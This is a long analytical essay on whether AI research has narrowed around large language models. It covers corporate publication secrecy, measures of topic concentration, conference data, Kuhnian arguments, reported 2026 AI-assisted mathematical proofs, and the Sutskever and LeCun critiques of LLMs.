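DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 with an account of how it had trained the model, which OpenAI had not provided for o1. Nature published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025, a step few commercial developers of large models had attempted. Other Chinese companies also published technical reports on their models in 2025. Alibaba did so for Qwen3, and Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 describes how the company changed the Muon optimizer to work in a very large training run. None of these companies released their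 full training data, so nobody outside can repeat the training exactly.

American companies also still release models. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight LLMs since GPT-2. As is usual, it did not publish the training data or the full training method. This lets anyone use the models while the company keeps the knowledge of how to make the next one.

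Market position probably explains much of the difference in how much companies publish. The leader has the most to lose, because its rivals can use whatever it publishes. A company that is behind loses less and can gain customers, recruits and a reputation. Google also had little to lose when it published the Transformer in 2017, because nobody was selling chatbots and the Transformer looked like an improvement to translation. If the pattern holds, a Chinese laboratory that took the lead would have the same reasons to become secretive, so academics cannot count on Chinese laboratories remaining as open as they are now.

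### Why a falling share is hard to interpret

A fall in companies' share of conference papers has at least four possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

| Explanation | What else one would expect to see | Data that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies do less open-ended research | Fewer people and chips on it, published or not | Staff and computing budgets by project |
| Companies keep more results secret | Fewer papers per researcher, while staff and patents hold up | Records of papers that managers blocked or delayed; papers and patents per employee |
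| Companies publish elsewhere | Steady output of preprints, reports and blog posts, with fewer conference submissions | Submission records; a match of each company's preprints with later conference papers |
| Others publish faster | A steady or rising number of company papers | Yearly counts by employer |

Of these explanations, growth in the number of papers by other authors is the easiest to check and has the most support. The five conferences in Coakley and colleagues' data published almost twice as many papers in 2024 as in 2021, and the number of company preprints tripled between 2021 and 2025. Neither figure fits a general retreat from publishing. Counts of company papers at each conference, which can be computed from the same data, would show whether other authors' growth explains all of the fall in companies' share or only part of it.

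The evidence that companies have moved their papers to other channels is weaker. Companies' share of papers held up better among preprints than at conferences, as would happen if they were still writing papers but submitting fewer to conferences. However, the preprints and conference papers differ in subject, quality and period, so the comparison is rough. ICLR offers a better test. It makes rejected submissions public as well as accepted ones, so researchers could see whether companies submitted fewer papers or referees accepted fewer of them.

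Blog posts are the hardest to trace. Muon, the training method that Moonshot and Microsoft's researchers built on, first became widely known through a blog post by the independent researcher Keller Jordan in late 2024, so a count of conference papers would have missed it. A technical report on a flagship model can represent the work of hundreds of people but counts as one paper. Google's reports on Gemini list more than a thousand authors. In Maganur and Kejriwal's data, the average company-only paper had 4.6 authors in 2021 and 7.7 in 2025, and a few very long author lists probably account for much of the increase.

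The company share began to fall by about 2021, at least a year before ChatGPT and two years before the GPT-4 report, so something other than secrecy must have started the decline. Secrecy can explain why the decline continued, or why it affected some subjects more than others. DeepMind's tighter publication rules became public only in 2025, after Coakley and colleagues' data ends, so a study of conference papers from 2025 and 2026 would better test the effect of those rules.

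Employment records could help distinguish secrecy from a decline in research. Akcigit and colleagues linked papers and patents to census records, and applying their method to recent data would show whether each company researcher now publishes less than in 2018. If papers per researcher fell while patents rose, secrecy or a turn toward products would be the more likely cause. If companies were employing fewer researchers, the number of researchers in the records would fall too.

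Public records do not distinguish a researcher working on a secret new architecture from one cleaning data for the next release. The share and takeover prices that economists used to study older company laboratories would help little here. They work poorly for Google and Meta, because those companies' prices depend mainly on advertising and the cloud, and they do not work at all for a private company such as OpenAI or Anthropic before its shares trade. Public companies report their research and development spending, but as a single figure that combines long-term experiments with work as minor as adding a button to an app.

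## Whether research topics have narrowed

It is easier to test whether AI research has narrowed than whether it has turned toward products, because papers are much better evidence of what researchers study than of why they study it. Computer science papers have been growing more alike since the mid-2010s, years before ChatGPT was released. But the field has grown so fast that many subjects with a shrinking share of papers still attract more papers each year than they used to.

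### Two measures of concentration

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal incomes are, and it works the same way for papers and topics. It is 0 when every topic has the same number of papers, and it gets closer to 1 as a few topics take more of them. To calculate it, put the n topics in order from smallest to largest. If x₁ is the number of papers on the smallest topic, x₂ the number on the next smallest, and N the total, then

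G = 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ) / (n·N) − (n + 1) / n

If 100 papers are split evenly across four topics, the sum in the first brackets is 250 and G = 500/400 − 5/4 = 0. If one topic has 70 papers and the others have 10 each, the sum is 340 and G = 680/400 − 5/4 = 0.45.

The coefficient can rise in a growing field even when research has not narrowed. Suppose the four topics keep 25 papers each while researchers start four new topics with one paper each. G rises from 0 to 0.46, although researchers have dropped no topics and now cover twice as many.

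The Jensen-Shannon distance needs no list of topics, because it compares the words of two papers directly. Let pᵢ be the fraction of the first paper's words that are word i, qᵢ the same fraction for the second paper, and mᵢ the average of the two. Then

D = √[ ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ) ]

Two papers that use the same words in the same proportions have a distance of 0, and two with no words in common have a distance of 1. If one paper were half "model" and half "language," and another were half "model" and half "proof," their distance would be √½, or about 0.71. More generally, if two papers share a fraction s of their text and have no other words in common, their distance D is √(1 − s).

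A field's diversity is the average distance between pairs of papers picked at random. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated it for about 440,000 computer science preprints from 2015 to 2025, using 100,000 random pairs from each year. They compared the papers' technical terms, which they recognised from the titles of Wikipedia pages and sections. Random papers have little in common, so the average is close to 1 and changes in it look tiny. In computer science it fell by 0.016 over the decade, from roughly 0.98. By the formula above, that is like two typical papers sharing about 7 percent of their terms instead of about 4 percent.

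### When the narrowing began

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022), first circulated in 2020, was one of the first large studies of this question. The researchers started with almost 89,000 papers posted up to August 2020 in four AI categories of arXiv, and added papers from other categories that used AI vocabulary unusually often. They sorted the abstracts into more than 550 topics with a topic model, software that groups words that tend to occur together.

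They measured diversity by how evenly the papers were spread over the topics, by how different the topics were from one another, and by a combination of the two. The two measures that include evenness rose strongly after 2012, when deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) took off, and stopped rising in 2017. The measure based only on differences between topics mostly levelled off earlier. The results were broadly the same with a different topic model or with the same number of papers drawn from every year, though some versions showed a decline at the end. So deep learning seems to have widened AI research for about five years, presumably because people kept trying it on new problems.

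Keywords across computer science as a whole began to concentrate in the same year. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. From each abstract they picked the ten words that were frequent there but rare in that year's other abstracts, then measured the inequality of the keyword counts with a Gini coefficient. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. It had not shifted with the rise of the web or the start of the deep learning boom in 2012. Using five or fifteen keywords per abstract gave the same break. Citations also became more unequal, as their coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly.

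In Bekkerman and colleagues' data, diversity fell almost steadily from 2015, the first year covered, and has fallen slightly more slowly since about 2021. The average distance fell by about 0.0019 a year up to 2022 and 0.0011 a year afterwards, but only three years of data follow the break, and one version of the test does not confirm the slowdown at the threshold the researchers set. The average distance hardly changed in mathematics and physics over the same decade, so preprints in general were probably not becoming more alike.

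From 2012 to 2017, AI papers were becoming more varied, while computer science papers were becoming less so, at least from 2015. These results can both be true because AI was spreading to new problems while taking a larger share of computer science, so two computer science papers picked at random were increasingly likely to both be AI papers. Lu and colleagues estimate that AI's share of computer science publications rose from 40 percent in 2017 to over 55 percent in 2025.

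The terms computer scientists use also suggest two waves. Bekkerman and colleagues ranked the thousand most common technical terms in 2015 and again in 2025.

| Term | Rank in 2015 | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 6 | 6 |
| Deep learning | 152 | 31 |
| Language model | 970 | 28 |
| Large language models | Outside the top 1,000 | 21 |
| Reinforcement learning | Outside the top 1,000 | 77 |
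| Data mining | 85 | 239 |
| Image processing | 133 | 491 |

Concentration therefore began with deep learning, at least five years before ChatGPT, so a change that started in 2022 cannot have caused it. ChatGPT strongly affected which subject researchers concentrated on, but it is much less clear that it sped up the concentration, because the Jensen-Shannon distance has fallen more slowly since then.

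### What else the measures pick up

Papers can become more alike even when their subjects do not. Bekkerman and colleagues found an example in health and life sciences, where diversity seemed to drop sharply after 2022. Most of the drop disappeared when they removed 105 standard phrases about licences, data availability and ethical approval, which journals increasingly require.

The equivalent phrases remained in the computer science text, and there are signs that they should have been removed there too. The full name of the NeurIPS conference rose from 107th to 15th among the most common terms, and that of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 257th to 56th. Those names occur mainly in reference lists, which grew from 682 to 1,261 words in the average paper. Layouts also became more alike, with the share of computer science preprints that followed a common seven-part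 order from abstract to references rising from 1 percent in 2015 to 19 percent in 2025. Some of the measured narrowing may therefore come from papers citing the same conferences and using the same headings. The growing number of references to AI conferences still reflects a shift toward AI, but it is weak evidence that researchers are all studying the same questions.

LLM writing tools could have a similar effect. Many authors now use them to draft or polish papers, and Bekkerman and colleagues identified 796 words, such as "underscore," that surged after 2022. These words are about twice as common in abstracts as in the body of a paper, and Lu and colleagues counted keywords only in abstracts. The effect on their counts is probably small, because 20 of the leading surge words made up only about half a percent of the words in abstracts by 2025. Writing tools also can't explain a rise that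 began in 2017.

The weakness of the Gini coefficient described earlier matters more here, because computer science has grown enormously and growth brings in many new keywords that only a handful of papers use. Lu and colleagues' coefficient covers every keyword that appears at least once in a year, so these rare keywords could raise it just as a shift toward popular ones would. They would not affect Bekkerman and colleagues' distance, so the agreement between the two studies is stronger evidence than either figure alone.

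### Companies and universities

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with at least one company author to the rest. Because the groups differed in size, they repeatedly drew 1,000 papers from each for the years after 2015. Company papers were less diverse on every version of every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems, advertising and the hardware that deep learning needs. Universities did relatively more on medical scans, healthcare, epidemics, law and ethics.

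A comparison of 188 individual organisations gave a weaker result. After the researchers adjusted for how many papers each one published, companies were clearly narrower than other organisations in only 5 of 18 versions of the analysis. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley appeared in the same group as Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error were wide. These universities also write the most papers with companies. Working with industry may have narrowed their research, or companies may prefer universities that already share their interests.

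Company papers received about twice as many citations, 26 on average against 14. The gap remained after adjusting for topic, year and number of institutions. This matters because companies made up only about a tenth of the organisations taking part in AI papers, too few to narrow the field much through their own publications. If they did narrow it, they must have done so mainly by influencing what others worked on. Klinger and colleagues think this is plausible, but say their analysis is descriptive and does not establish it. One way to test it would be to check whether researchers who cite or collaborate with companies later change their topics.

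Their data also stop in the summer of 2020, when GPT-3 was new. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Bekkerman and colleagues separate company papers from university papers, so their results can't be used to compare how far each group moved toward LLMs after ChatGPT. That comparison would also have to account for companies now withholding some of their work on LLMs, which could make their published research look more diverse than their research as a whole.

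### Researchers who switched to AI

Research topics could narrow because new people enter popular subjects or because established researchers change subject. Lu and colleagues tried to measure how often researchers change subject. They labelled 3.7 million authors as working in AI, computer systems or theory in each year, based on the field of most of their papers, and counted each time an author's label changed from one active year to the next. Of the 918,862 changes, 53.8 percent were to AI.

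That percentage doesn't account for people who left AI. But the other 46.2 percent of changes ended in systems or theory, and not all of those people came from AI. So over the 36 years, at least 70,000 more switches went into AI than out of it, with a net inflow every year.

Many of these switches may be small. Someone who writes two systems papers and one AI paper in one year, and the reverse in the next, counts as having switched. The AI label is also broad. It covers fuzzy logic, robot navigation, spam detection and QR codes, so a person can move into AI without working on LLMs. With only three labels, the data show that people moved toward AI but not whether AI itself became narrower.

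Researchers at about the 82nd percentile of their peers for number of publications were the most likely to move into AI. Lu and colleagues describe the typical mover as mid-career, but the curve they fitted peaks almost 32 years after a person's first publication, which most people would call late in a career. Researchers who had spent a long time in their current subfield were less likely to move, as were those who were publishing a lot that year.

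### New ideas after each breakthrough

Lu and colleagues argue that each big advance in AI uses up ideas as well as creating them. They treat every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counts as established when at least ten papers use it in each of two consecutive years, as new the first time this happens, and as dead after three years without it. They look at the periods around AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and the Transformer, introduced in 2017.

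The share of new nouns jumped with both AlexNet and the Transformer, then decayed. The number of active nouns followed an S-shaped curve after each advance, with a higher ceiling each time. At the end of each cycle, the number fell below the curve, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. Since 2022, the number already seems to be bending downward while the expansion continues, but Lu and colleagues warn that the data for this period are too thin for a definitive claim.

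That warning is worth taking seriously. A noun counts as established in 2024 only if ten papers also use it in 2025, and the researchers downloaded their database in December 2025, before it could have recorded all of that year's papers. Missing papers would make the latest ideas look scarcer than they are. The method also makes some decline after a surge unavoidable, because a noun can be new only once, so the surges are more informative than the declines. Nouns are only a rough measure of ideas, since "transformer" was a word long before anyone used it for a neural network.

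Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, gives the argument some support. The researchers applied the same method there and found a surge and decline in new nouns around cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules, and a smaller one around AlphaFold. Universities and public laboratories did much of the work on the microscopes, so the cycle can evidently occur without companies in charge. A similar pattern in AI therefore does not by itself indicate commercial influence.

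### Reviewing rules that could narrow a field

Conference rules adopted for practical reasons might add to concentration. Several conferences, including ICLR and ICML, now expect people who submit more papers to review more, because submissions have outgrown the supply of reviewers. Lu and colleagues suspect that this gives prolific authors too much influence over which papers are accepted. They built a simulation because the policy is too recent, and too close in time to the LLM boom, for them to measure its effect on real papers.

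The simulation has 100 imaginary scientists, each with a position on a two-dimensional map of topics. Five of them submit about 20 papers a round and start close together near the centre of the map. The other 95 submit about two each and start spread out. Three reviewers score each paper, marking it down if it lies far from their own interests, and the conference accepts the top quarter. The scientists then drift toward the topics of their papers, especially the accepted ones, and the process runs for 120 rounds.

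A scientist's chance of being picked as a reviewer depends on how well the paper's topic matches their interests and on a weight of 1 + ρk, where k is the number of papers they submitted and ρ is the strength of the rule. Without the rule, ρ is 0 and the five prolific scientists have 5 percent of the total weight. When ρ is 3, each of the five has a weight of 61 and each of the others has a weight of 7, so the five have about 31 percent of the total. As ρ rises, the accepted papers cluster more closely around the tastes of those five, and the scientists' interests become more alike.

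Much of that result comes from the assumptions. In the simulation, distance from the reviewer's taste lowers a paper's score 7.5 times as much as the same distance from the author's expertise, which is the simulation's measure of quality. Reviewers who cared mainly about quality would narrow the field less. The five prolific scientists also start out agreeing with one another. Lu and colleagues call the simulation an "illustrative existence proof", not a prediction. It shows how a sensible workload rule could accidentally narrow a field, but not whether the rule has done so at any real conference.

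### How many papers are about LLMs

The studies of word distances and keyword counts cover computer science in general. For LLMs in particular, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted topics in 80,814 papers at five conferences from 2017 to 2025, using keywords that authors supplied and keywords that software extracted from titles.

Whether research topics appear to have narrowed depends heavily on which phrase one counts. In 2025, about 1,296 of the 19,800 papers at the five conferences, or 6.5 percent, had the exact topic "large language models." It was the most common single topic, having overtaken reinforcement learning in 2024. But 3,720 papers, or 19 percent, had some keyword that contained "language model," including variants such as vision-language models, which handle pictures as well as text. This wider count had never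 reached 340 a year before 2023.

Growth was fastest at ACL, the main conference on language processing, where the number of papers on large language models (LLMs) rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025. Machine translation peaked there at 64 papers in 2019 and has been flat since 2022. CVPR, a computer vision conference, had no papers on LLMs before 2020, but LLMs are now among its ten most common topics.

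Subjects other than LLMs also took off. Papers on diffusion models rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025, while reinforcement learning continued to grow steadily. Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict which topics would surge. In a test on past data, 27 percent of the topics their method flagged did surge, about twice the rate for topics in general. For 2026 to 2028, it flags reasoning, AI agents, LLMs that handle several kinds of input, LLMs that look up documents, and world models. Of these, only world models are mainly an alternative to LLMs, and Yann LeCun's new company is pursuing them.

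### Language researchers at other conferences

Some of the growth in these counts comes from researchers sending their papers to different conferences. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 established language processing researchers. The share of their papers going to general machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR rose from about 4 percent in 2015 to 31 percent by 2025. The share going to language conferences stayed just under 80 percent until 2020 and then fell to 63 percent.

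Newcomers working on language also shifted toward general machine learning conferences. Among new authors who soon wrote at least three papers on language as first author, the share who published mostly at language conferences fell from 84 percent of those who started in 2019 to 74 percent of those who started in 2024. The share who published mostly at general machine learning conferences rose from 5 to 21 percent.

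Jurgens found that changes in topic explained less of researchers' move between conferences than changes in where they send papers on a given topic. Citations are one incentive to move. By matching similar papers, he estimated that a paper gets 75 to 118 percent more citations at a general machine learning conference than it would at a language conference, though matching cannot rule out that authors send their strongest work to the general conferences.

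This drift can make the machine learning conferences appear to have narrowed even if no researcher has changed subject. Khanbayov and Kurban's five conferences include NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, but not EMNLP, a large natural language processing conference. An LLM paper that would have gone to EMNLP a few years earlier adds one to their count if it goes to NeurIPS, even though the work is the same. The drift probably accounts for part of the more than tenfold rise in three years, but it is too small to account for all of it. The drift began to speed up between 2020 and 2022, so it too started before ChatGPT.

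### Share and amount

The clearest figures on both the share and the number of papers are for theory. Coakley and colleagues classified papers from five conferences as theoretical or experimental, and found that the theoretical share fell from 10 percent in 2014 to 6 percent in 2024. Over the same decade, the total number of papers rose from 1,206 to 12,026, so the number of theoretical papers rose about sixfold, from about 120 a year to about 720. From 2015, when the theoretical share peaked at 15 percent, the number rose about two and a half times, from about 290 to 720.

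Unlike the total, the number of theoretical papers fell at IJCAI, a general AI conference with a long tradition of work on logic and reasoning. It went from about 137 in 2015 (24 percent of 569 papers) to about 71 in 2024 (9 percent of 790). Someone who has attended IJCAI for years could reasonably report that theory is disappearing, even though NeurIPS has more of it than ever.

Counting theoretical papers is a poor way to measure fundamental research, because a careful experiment on why a network generalises can be as fundamental as a proof. Much of the university work on LLMs is of that kind. These figures show a shift in method from proofs toward experiments, which is one of several things people may mean when they say that AI has become less scientific.

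The number of papers on topics other than LLMs has grown. The five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied accepted 8,733 papers in 2022, of which fewer than 340 had a keyword containing "language model." The number of other papers almost doubled, from roughly 8,400 in 2022 to about 16,100 in 2025. This overstates the growth of other work, because keywords miss papers that use an LLM without mentioning it in the title. But even if half of all the papers in 2025 were about LLMs, the remaining 9,900 would outnumber all the papers that those conferences accepted in 2022.

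Computer science outside AI has probably grown too, though less. Lu and colleagues estimate that AI's share of publications rose from 40 to 55 percent between 2017 and 2025, so the share of other papers fell from 60 to 45 percent. The number of those other papers still increased if total publications grew by more than a third over the period, which is just under 4 percent a year.

Individual subjects can still shrink in absolute terms. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined 32,559 papers on language, vision and machine learning. Between 2019 and 2024, the growing topics were mostly in vision and LLMs, while several older machine learning topics declined. The study aimed to sample about 1,500 papers per community each year, so it can show which topics lost share but not whether the number of papers on them fell. Research on symbolic methods, which represent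 knowledge as explicit rules and logic, also became a smaller part of AI in Klinger and colleagues' data. They acknowledge that some of their measures are relative and so may understate the range of ideas that a growing community is exploring.

Paper counts also leave out computing power. The number of papers on alternatives could rise while the research behind them gets a smaller share of compute, and perhaps even less in total.

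### One topic or a tool for many

These counts all group papers about LLMs together, but Rogers and Luccioni (2024) point out in *Position* that researchers don't agree on what an LLM is. They propose that an LLM can generate text from context, has learned from a very large body of text (at least a billion tokens for English), and is useful for tasks other than the one it trained on. By these criteria BERT is an LLM, and so is an n-gram model, a much older kind that predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences, if it has learned from enough text.

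When the rise in language model research began depends on which papers are counted. The number of papers that use the term "large language model" rises suddenly after 2022, but including work on BERT and related models moves the start back to 2018 or 2019. The surge after ChatGPT would then look more like a sharp acceleration, accompanied by a change in terminology.

A more difficult problem is that an LLM can be the subject of research, part of a larger system or an instrument. One paper is about why LLMs invent facts, and another uses an LLM to steer a robot. Jurgens used an LLM to sort papers by topic for research on where scientists publish, and his abstract mentions LLMs in its second sentence. A keyword count might well group all of these together. His own classifier had this problem with papers from the machine learning conferences, where its errors were mostly papers on general methods,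 such as making models run faster, that used an LLM only as a test case.

How concentrated research appears can depend on whether papers are sorted by method or by question. If 70 of the 100 papers in the earlier four-topic example used LLMs and 10 used each of three other methods, the Gini coefficient by method would be 0.45. But if the same papers included 25 each on translation, medicine, software and robots, the coefficient by question would be 0. Researchers can share a method and study different questions, as physicists who use calculus do.

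Research communities still seem to be separate, judging by their citations. Muntakim and colleagues found that language, vision and machine learning papers mostly cite their own community, more than they would if citations were spread evenly, and that language and vision are the least connected. Their data run to 2024, when both fields were already using similar models. Vision researchers seem to have adopted methods from language research but not its research questions.

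Testing the claim that exploratory research has shrunk, however, requires counting papers by method. A paper that applies an LLM to a new medical problem still uses the dominant approach. A field could look diverse when its papers are sorted by question, even if almost all of them relied on the Transformer. The broad studies of concentration don't separate diversity of questions from diversity of methods. To do so, someone would have to label each paper by both its question and the kind of model it uses, then count the papers that use something other than a Transformer. Language models can now do that kind of labelling cheaply. Coakley and colleagues put the cost of feeding all their papers into the model they used at about $220.

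## The arguments for and against concentrating on language models

Even if nearly every AI paper relied on the Transformer, that would not show that anything had gone wrong. Almost all geneticists study DNA, and this is not considered a problem. Concentration does harm only if a neglected approach would have worked better or if researchers will need it later, and experts disagree about how likely that is.

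### How predictable the returns to scale are

Companies stay with LLMs partly because they can roughly predict how much additional compute will improve the models. Ilya Sutskever, who helped create GPT-3 and now runs a company looking for a different approach, agrees. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that companies love scaling because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources." The head of a research group can only ask people to come up with something, without a similar assurance of results.

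The forecasts are reliable, but the gains they promise are small. In the curve that OpenAI's researchers published in 2020, an LLM's prediction error L falls with training compute C roughly as

L = A × C^(−0.05)

where A is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 0.89, an 11 percent cut, and a hundred times the compute cuts it by 21 percent. Small cuts in this error have sometimes brought large gains in what a model can do, as they did between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but the curve does not forecast those gains. Sutskever thought another hundredfold increase would make a difference without transforming everything.

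The curve also covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the supply of text is finite. Companies have since put much of their compute into reinforcement learning. Patel said he knew of no equally clean relationship for whatever companies scale next. Sutskever described companies employing teams to invent practice tasks, and suspected that the teams sometimes took their ideas from the tests used to judge the finished model. The argument from predictability was therefore strongest in about 2020, when much of the available text was still unused and the curve could be followed much further.

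The argument for concentrating on language models is also based on the risk to a single company. If ten companies each make the same safe choice, the whole field depends on one approach.

### Normal science

The historian Thomas Kuhn gave a better reason for a whole field to concentrate. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that scientists who share a paradigm, meaning a set of accepted methods and model solutions, can stop arguing about foundations and spend years on details. He called this everyday work of a settled field "normal science." Muon is an example from AI. Researchers at Moonshot and Microsoft could both build on this training rule because they were training much the same kind of network.

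Kuhn also thought that normal science leads a field out of its paradigm, because scientists notice that something is wrong only when they know precisely what to expect. On this view, the field may find a replacement for LLMs soonest if thousands of people push them until they fail in a way that nobody can explain.

Lu and colleagues address this objection and grant that concentration can be efficient. But they think that when a paradigm stops producing advances, researchers will have to build its successor from ideas it has not absorbed, and fewer of those ideas will be available if everybody has stopped working on them. They compare this with Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia. Over the following millennia its people lost bone tools, fishing and cold-weather clothing, and researchers have used formal models to attribute such losses to a shrinking number of learners.

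Archaeologists dispute that explanation, and the comparison is loose in any case. An abandoned neural network design remains in the published literature, often with code that still runs. But the skill of making an unfashionable method work can disappear, because people seldom write it down. Lu and colleagues measured how far attention had narrowed, but not whether the field had lost anything it needed. They concede that nobody can yet predict which line of research will start the next cycle, and argue that this is why variety should be protected now. The same uncertainty means that nobody can say how much variety is enough.

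Reviewers have become less confident in their reviews, even though shared methods should make papers easier to judge. Across 73,089 reviews at 45 conferences and other venues, Lu and colleagues found that reviewers' stated confidence fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. They suspect that many newcomers have joined the pool of reviewers and that many reviewers now receive papers using AI methods they don't know well. Confidence also fell outside AI, so growth in submissions may explain much of the decline. Whatever the cause, the community of competent judges that Kuhn thought a paradigm creates seems to be under strain.

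### Mathematics in 2026

Supporters of concentration can now point to results unrelated to chatbots. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of the company's LLM, Claude, to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture says that all the important zeros of a certain function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out, lie on a single line. Claude did not prove it, but according to Anthropic it raised the known minimum share of these zeros that lie on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent.

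The next month OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had settled a question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a solution could break down, with some tiny part of the fluid flowing infinitely fast. The model proved that it can. This was the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, to be solved. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins had already circulated among mathematicians, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

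On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, describes how volunteers confirmed it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools found that the theorem it proves is identical to the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several separate programs then checked the proof, including two that are mathematically guaranteed, relative to set theory, not to accept a false one.

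The proof is fundamental research in mathematics by the definition used for basic research. It is much harder to call it fundamental research in AI, because it contains nothing about neural networks and does not explain how Claude came up with its part of the argument. The AI research lay in making a model capable of such work, which Anthropic did while developing models it sells. The proof is still important evidence about the dominant approach to AI, because it shows that an LLM can help solve a problem that people had failed to solve for 167 years.

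Alpöge's motives are as hard to sort out as those of the Transformer's inventors. The problem had interested him since he was a student, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But he also wrote that the announcement's timing was limited by a constraint he had discussed with the leaders of Anthropic, which sells Claude and benefits from the news.

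The result may also be incomplete as fundamental research, which aims at understanding, because mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet know why. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, too long for a person to read. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas.

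Torres also quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. University mathematicians produced nearly all of that work, on many small problems with no common programme. The most impressive achievement of the concentrated approach therefore depended on dispersed work in another field, which supports Lu and colleagues' position.

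Critics of LLMs also reply that mathematics is the best case for these models. A computer can check a proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn which ones succeeded. Hardly any other science allows this. Yann LeCun said in Seoul in October that today's AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to the Korean news site iNews24.

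### Sutskever and LeCun on what LLMs lack

Sutskever argues that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." They do very well on hard tests but make elementary mistakes, such as fixing a bug by introducing a second one, then fixing the second by bringing back the first. He compares LLMs to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He says a student who also does well after only 100 hours of practice will probably have the better career.

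Sutskever thinks evolution prepared people to learn vision, balance and dexterity quickly, but that it cannot explain how quickly they learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent. He infers that the brain has a better method of learning, and that a machine could have it too. He has ideas about the method but would not discuss them, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely."

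He was speaking about the models of late 2025. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is consistent with his view, since it uses most of 50 years of number theory, as one would expect from a student who knows every technique. But if enormous amounts of practice are enough for one of the hardest problems in mathematics, learning from few examples matters mainly where practice is scarce or expensive, as in medicine or running a company.

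According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever clarified after the interview that scaling would keep bringing improvements and progress would not stall, but "something important" would still be missing. This claim seems hard to disprove, though he does forecast a system that learns as well as a person in five to 20 years. He also expects companies that stick with the present approach to earn enormous revenue even if the technology stalls, so strong sales would not be evidence against his view.

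LeCun's case is about the physical world. His lecture in April 2026, described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), included the claim that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world." He wants them to have a world model, which takes the present state of the world and an action the system might take and predicts the next state:

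next state = f(present state, action)

A system that accurately predicts the results of its actions can plan by considering several actions and choosing the one with the best predicted outcome. In April LeCun said that almost none of the AI agents then in use could do this.

He thinks text is a poor route to such a model. LLMs do well at programs and proofs because the next word is fairly predictable, but most information from the real world is not, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. For example, nobody can predict how every leaf in a video will move. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports that his company, AMI, is building what he calls a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. Such a system predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and ignores unpredictable details like the movement of each leaf.

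LeCun's conclusions are much stronger than Sutskever's. He called the idea that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS," and Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes his advice to researchers not to work on LLMs. At a 2026 conference, he said LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" on signals such as video from industrial sensors (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026).

There is some evidence that a model can learn about a world from sequences alone. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a Transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They could then read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal there. However, Othello has only 64 squares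 and no noise, so this result does not address LeCun's objection about noise.

Sutskever and LeCun both think that people learn better than LLMs, but each weakens the other's examples. LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. Sutskever mentioned this example to Patel and attributed the teenager's ability partly to evolution, adding that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive. He prefers to rely on mathematics and programming, but LeCun makes an exception for LLMs in those two areas, so accepting both men's concessions leaves a much weaker case than either of them makes.

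Both also run companies that need investors to believe the present approach has limits. They left good positions to act on these views, so their financial interest is no reason to dismiss them. But neither has published results showing his alternative beating an LLM at something LLMs do well.

### Recursive architectures

John Langford, whose group Microsoft moved out of its research laboratory in September, makes the narrower, more testable claim that companies are neglecting better designs within the dominant approach. His main example is recursion, the idea behind his group's Full Bandwidth Transformer.

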